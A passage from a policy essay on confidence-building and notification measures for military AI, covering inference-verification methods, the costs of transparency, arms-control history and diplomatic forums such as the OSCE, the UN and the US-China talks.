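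Cankaya found that most of the noise isn't random. Repeated runs of several models matched to the last bit when the type of chip, the software versions, the number format, the way the chips shared the work and the number of requests handled at once were all the same. The exceptions came from a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya then wrote a program that reproduced a full pass through Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, on ordinary processors, without the graphics chip that the owner had used. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method, which checks random parts of the computation in milliseconds, where earlier cryptographic methods took minutes, but gives only an approximate answer.

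Both methods test whether a particular model produced a particular output. That could matter after an incident involving headquarters software such as Maven, if one government said that the program had recommended a strike and the other suspected that a person had made the decision. Neither method can show what the program will recommend tomorrow. The auditor would also need either the model itself or a secure facility that both sides trusted, and it is hard to imagine an army giving a rival the means to re-run its targeting software.

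### What openness costs

Access that reassures a rival can also help it win. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives this as the first of three warnings from the history of arms control, drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. The tradeoff is particularly sharp for software, as with the Amber Heron entries on lost contact and jamming. Observers who see that a boat turns away from any ship within 2,000 metres also learn how to herd it, while an inspector who photographs a tank learns much less about how to destroy it.

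Better monitoring technology does not remove the difficulty. Daley gives the example of an agreement to declare large AI training runs. Records of chip use that look harmless could reveal how often a laboratory experiments or how reliable a country's computers are, particularly once better AI analyses the stored records. A state that fears this will release less. Its rival will then have more doubts, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access.

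Daley uses the 1963 nuclear test ban talks to illustrate the politics of inspection. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Neither figure came from a scientific calculation, and both governments knew that inspectors could spy. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. Daley proposes that monitors report only whether a state has complied, and that the inspected state be able to check what they collected. Researchers have measured leaks of this kind in six limited tasks, but not against a government trying to exploit them.

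States that share good ways to test military AI may help their rivals build more reliable weapons. Horowitz and Scharre see this as the main drawback of openness about testing, and suggest sharing how the bureaucracy works but not the technical methods. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) were less worried in the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley. They argued that safety and performance are separate lines of research, which is why AI companies often publish safety research but keep performance research private. That may hold for a chatbot that refuses to explain bomb-making, but making a drone fly home when it can't interpret its surroundings and making it find the right target are both matters of reliability, and an enemy benefits from both.

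A rival's unreliable machines are dangerous too, because they may fire by mistake. Whether that danger outweighs the danger of improving the rival's forces depends on how likely war is. Suppose that sharing test methods would cut the yearly chance of a serious accident with a rival's machines from 5 to 2 per cent, and that such an accident does 10 units of harm. Sharing then prevents an average of 0.3 units of harm a year. Suppose it also makes the rival's forces better, so that a war would do 110 units of harm instead of 100. Sharing is worth it as long as the yearly chance of war is below 3 per cent. These numbers are invented. The example also leaves out accidents that start wars, which would strengthen the case for sharing, and the possibility that a rival grows bolder as its weapons improve, which would weaken it.

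Some sceptics would object before reaching this calculation. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress how much AI could add to a state's power. Their argument is strongest against limits on AI itself and weaker against publishing a test procedure, which imposes no limits.

### Do these measures need verification at all?

Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Quantify* that an arms control agreement is "only as strong as its ability to verify compliance". The claim is persuasive for treaties that cut weapons, because a state that scraps its missiles while its rival secretly keeps some may lose a war.

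Horowitz and Scharre argue that testing takes time but, in peacetime, mostly benefits the military that does it. A state that tests its drones carefully ends up with better drones even if its rival is less careful. Participants in the CNAS exercise thought the same of rules for uncrewed vehicles and wanted Washington to adopt them even if China cheated. States can follow such rules without checking on each other, much as drivers keep to one side of the road to avoid a crash.

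Horowitz and Scharre see a risk in a broader code of conduct. A government might believe its rivals were following the code, cut its own programmes, and find itself exposed when they cheated. Horowitz and Scharre think democracies run this risk more than other states, because their bureaucracies tend to make them comply with what they sign. In wartime, commanders may also not want to wait for the tests. So an unverified rule should require only what a state would be content to do even if its rivals did not.

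A rule that states publish their test procedures can make machines safer, but it does little to reassure a worried neighbour, because a state planning an attack can publish a procedure as easily as a peaceful state can. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, gives a partial answer. Lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence, and easier still when there is no rule others can cite to expose the lie. If an incident shows that a state's published promise was false, the state is at least embarrassed.

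The United States and China declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain in February 2026, and verification was not the only obstacle, as Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports.

How much checking a measure needs depends on how much harm a lie could do. Mittelsteadt quotes the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who wanted verification to catch any militarily significant violation in time to respond. By that standard, the neighbour in the Amber Heron example can accept an unverified line about target approval, since a false entry would not put it in danger during the exercise. But a captain who lets an armed boat come close because of a promise that it will never fire first would have no time to respond if the promise were false. The captain should rely instead on the distance the boat keeps, which the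 ship's own radar can measure.

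## Which states could agree on such measures, and where?

No group of states has yet agreed to announce exercises specifically because they involve AI, or to let foreign officers watch trials of autonomous weapons. Several forums could adopt such a rule, but some decide by consensus, so a single member can block it. The UN General Assembly can pass a resolution over the great powers' objections, but the resolution would not bind them. Other groups move faster because at least one of the great powers stays out.

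| Forum | Latest result | Who objected or stayed out | Duty to announce or show military AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSCE | Vienna Document, last reissued in 2011 | Russia sets conditions for any revision | None specific to AI, only exercises above the size thresholds |
| UN General Assembly | Resolution on military AI, December 2025 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against | None |
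| UN expert group on autonomous weapons | Mandate to draft a text in 2027 and 2028 | Russia and the United States opposed a mandate for a treaty | None |
| Summits on responsible military AI | Declaration of February 2026 | The United States and China declined to sign | None |
| US-led Political Declaration | Text of November 2023 | China and Russia | None |
| United States and China | Channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | All other states | Incidents only |

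### The OSCE

The OSCE already has the standard forms, communications network and trained inspectors that a notification regime needs. The United States and Russia are members, but China is not. Any of the 57 member states can also block a change to the Vienna Document.

The United States supports "modernizing the Vienna Document", the American diplomat Dave Haugen told the OSCE's military forum on 11 March 2026, in a speech that the American mission published as *U.S. Statement for the Forum for Security Co-operation* (2026). He named no particular change and did not mention AI. His speech marked thirty years of the arms control agreement that followed the war in Bosnia, which he said showed that enemies can accept verifiable limits once the fighting ends.

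The lesson from Bosnia is hard to apply to Russia. Bosnia and its neighbours accepted arms limits while a NATO-led force of about 60,000 was stationed in Bosnia, and nobody could put Russia under that kind of pressure.

Years before the invasion of Ukraine, Russian diplomats said they would discuss a new Vienna Document only after NATO gave up its policy of containing Russia and resumed normal military cooperation. In a joint statement in December 2026, Russia and Belarus similarly demanded that NATO and EU states remove the "root causes" of the crisis. Both demands are political, so better wording on drones or software would not satisfy Moscow. Russia has also stopped supplying data under the existing rules.

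Willing states can agree on such measures without waiting for Russia. The Vienna Document's chapter on regional measures encourages neighbours to agree on extra steps among themselves. Finland, Sweden and Norway could start announcing drone exercises to one another next year, but this would probably add little confidence, since they hardly suspect each other of planning an attack.

### The United Nations

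*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, describes two tracks in the UN's work on military AI, one for autonomous weapons and a newer one for everything else.

The newer track began in December 2024 with General Assembly resolution 79/239, which asked the secretary-general, António Guterres, to collect states' views. Only 31 states replied, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons about a year earlier. Guterres's June 2025 report drew eleven priorities for further talks from the replies, one of which was transparency and confidence-building measures. He encouraged states to write such measures region by region, which suits notification because a useful trigger for a notice depends on local borders and waters.

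Resolution 80/58 followed in December 2025, with 167 states in favour, 5 against and 5 abstaining. Russia and the United States voted against it, while China neither opposed it nor abstained. The resolution's main decision was to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, where states could comment on the report. It gave participants no mandate to draft anything.

The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, has had more success getting the great powers to take part. Its new centre on AI, peace and security has received money from all five major nuclear powers, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). In October 2026 the centre launched a forum on military AI, although the institute's head was vague about what it would do. The centre can draft a model notice but cannot oblige states to send one.

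The older talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. A Group of Governmental Experts has discussed lethal autonomous weapons there since 2017. On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted a report by consensus.

In the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, says the agreed elements cover what counts as such a weapon, how the laws of war apply, human control and judgement, ways to reduce risks over a weapon's life, and responsibility for its use. His list does not include advance notice or observers. Most delegations probably never thought of exercise notification as part of the group's work, because the convention is about what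 weapons do to people in war and notification deals with misreadings in peacetime.

The group's definition is narrow too. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. That would exclude drones that only take photographs along a border and software that helps a headquarters plan an offensive, which are two of the cases that worry neighbours most.

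At the review conference in November, seven states, including Austria and Brazil, wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding text or were open to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. The conference settled for two more years of work, in which the experts are to "elaborate" an instrument and decide its legal form last. Guterres had wanted states to act by the end of 2026. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, told the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

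Large majorities have not changed this. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons three weeks before the conference. The year before, 164 voted in favor, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. The United States had supported the 2024 version.

### Summits and declarations

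The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). In The Hague in February 2023, about 60 states endorsed a short call to action, including the United States and China. The hosts had not invited Russia. In Seoul in 2024, a similar number endorsed a Blueprint for Action, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed the declaration, and the United States and China declined.

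The texts set out principles, such as compliance with international law and safeguards against malfunctions. A state can endorse all of them without telling its neighbours anything about its exercises. Afina, in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, summarises the five regional consultations that preceded the Spanish summit. Participants wanted fewer principles and more practical tools, which might favour exercise notification. But many states said they would rather negotiate with each other at the UN.

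The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the first summit and revised it in November 2023. More than fifty states have endorsed it, mostly US allies and partners, but China and Russia have not. The endorsing states promise measures including legal reviews, rigorous testing, and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. They also promise to publish appropriate information about how they carry out these commitments, which is the closest the declaration comes to notification.

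The February draft also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November text left that out. Britain, France and the United States had already jointly pledged to maintain such control in 2022, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for it in Lima in November 2024. Russia has not joined either statement. Guterres has asked every nuclear-armed state to make the pledge.

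These pledges are valuable, but outsiders cannot observe whether a state keeps them, and they do not cover the warning software that advises the person who decides.

### Washington and Beijing

The closest thing to an agreement on AI notification came in September 2026. Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Within a week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for such incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese account, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The texts match closely, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred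 name for AI.

This is a duty to warn about accidents, and the two governments did not agree to announce anything in advance. On 17 November, with the talks still due, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Bessent had spoken of incidents involving each side's models, which suggests cases like a chatbot helping hackers more than a naval drone straying off course.

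Economic officials prepared the deal, which may help or hurt. A channel outside the defence ministries might survive if China again cut off military talks over Taiwan. But a finance ministry that received an alert about a drone would still have to get it to the captain of the destroyer. Before Norway launched a research rocket in 1995, its letter of notice reached Russia's foreign ministry but not the radar crews.

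The military side of the summit may matter more here. The two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications and prevention between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The one-page Chinese statement gave few details.

Officials had some groundwork to draw on. The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run unofficial talks on AI and national security. Their experts compiled a shared glossary of AI terms, which matters because an officer cannot fill in a line such as "software proposes targets" if the two armies mean different things by it. Unofficial talks also let former generals and diplomats test an idea that neither government has to defend, though such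 talks are not binding.

Mistrust is still considerable. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) mentions accusations of AI theft alongside the shared interest in cybersecurity and crisis management. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement and argues for regular contact before a crisis.

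### Three routes compared

States that want notices about military AI could amend the Vienna Document, wait for an accord between the United States and China, or start sending notices themselves and hope that others do the same.

| | Amending the Vienna Document | US-China accord | Unilateral notices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | 57 states, without China | Two states | One, then whoever copies it |
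| Speed | Years, and only with Russia's consent | Days to announce a channel, much longer to settle its rules | As soon as a government decides |
| Likely compliance | Good in most of Europe, poor from Russia | Uneven, since China has cut contacts in past disputes | Good while notices suit the sender |
| Main weakness | One state can block it | Leaves out Russia, Taiwan and US allies | Rivals may never respond |

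The first route has by far the widest reach, because one amendment would cover all 57 states, which form 1,596 pairs. But only a few dozen of those pairs contain two states that might fight each other, and most of the dangerous ones include Russia or Belarus. The process is also slow even in good conditions, and the Stockholm talks took two years and eight months.

An accord between Washington and Beijing would cover only one pair of states, though perhaps the most dangerous one. Other countries could later sign versions of it, as other navies did with the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. George Chen, a consultant whom Sedensky quotes, expects the AI mechanism to set a precedent for other countries. Compliance is doubtful, however, since the two sides have made little use of the voluntary notices in their 2014 memorandum.

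Unilateral notices have worked quickly when the other side wanted to respond. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. No treaty followed, and Western governments later doubted that Russia had kept all its promises.

In April 2022 the United States promised not to destroy satellites in missile tests, which leave debris in orbit, and invited other states to do the same. More than thirty states made the promise within two years, but almost none of them had ever tested an anti-satellite missile. Russia and China, which had, did not join.

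If a Western state started giving notice of its drone exercises now, the practice would probably follow the second pattern. The notices would still be useful even if no rival copied them, because once a state has promised to send them, its neighbours can draw conclusions from a missing one. Norway already goes some way towards this by briefing Russia on exercises that don't require observers.

### Can only friends agree?

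One view is that these measures work only between states that already lean towards restraint. The last few years fit this view well. States that felt little threat from one another signed the declarations, while the three great powers voted no, abstained or stayed away whenever a text came close to imposing a real constraint. The Stockholm rules also needed a Soviet leader who wanted better relations, and the Vienna Document stopped working properly when Russia went to war.

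Others reply that the Cold War rules were agreements between enemies, and the dates support them. In May 1972 the United States mined the harbour of Haiphong, in North Vietnam, while Soviet merchant ships were inside. About two weeks later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. A year after a war scare, India and Pakistan agreed to notify each other of military exercises. The American-Russian agreement on missile launches has survived the invasion of Ukraine and the end of New START.

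The 1972 example also supports the first view a little, because Moscow signed during a summit at which both sides wanted détente. Still, wanting to avoid an accident is a much weaker condition than being friends. In the agreements that enemies kept, each side stood to lose from a mistake, could detect most breaches with its own sensors, and revealed little about how it would fight. The Vienna Document required more openness, and its rules no longer constrained Russia once relations collapsed.

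Russia and NATO are unlikely to exchange notices about AI in headquarters exercises while the war in Ukraine lasts, because the notices would reveal a good deal and neither side could verify them. An agreement between the United States and China on how far uncrewed vessels must keep from warships is more plausible, because both navies can check distances by radar and both would suffer from a collision. The planned memorandum on military crises would be a natural place for it, though China's refusal to apply the 2014 rules in parts of the South China Sea would remain a problem.
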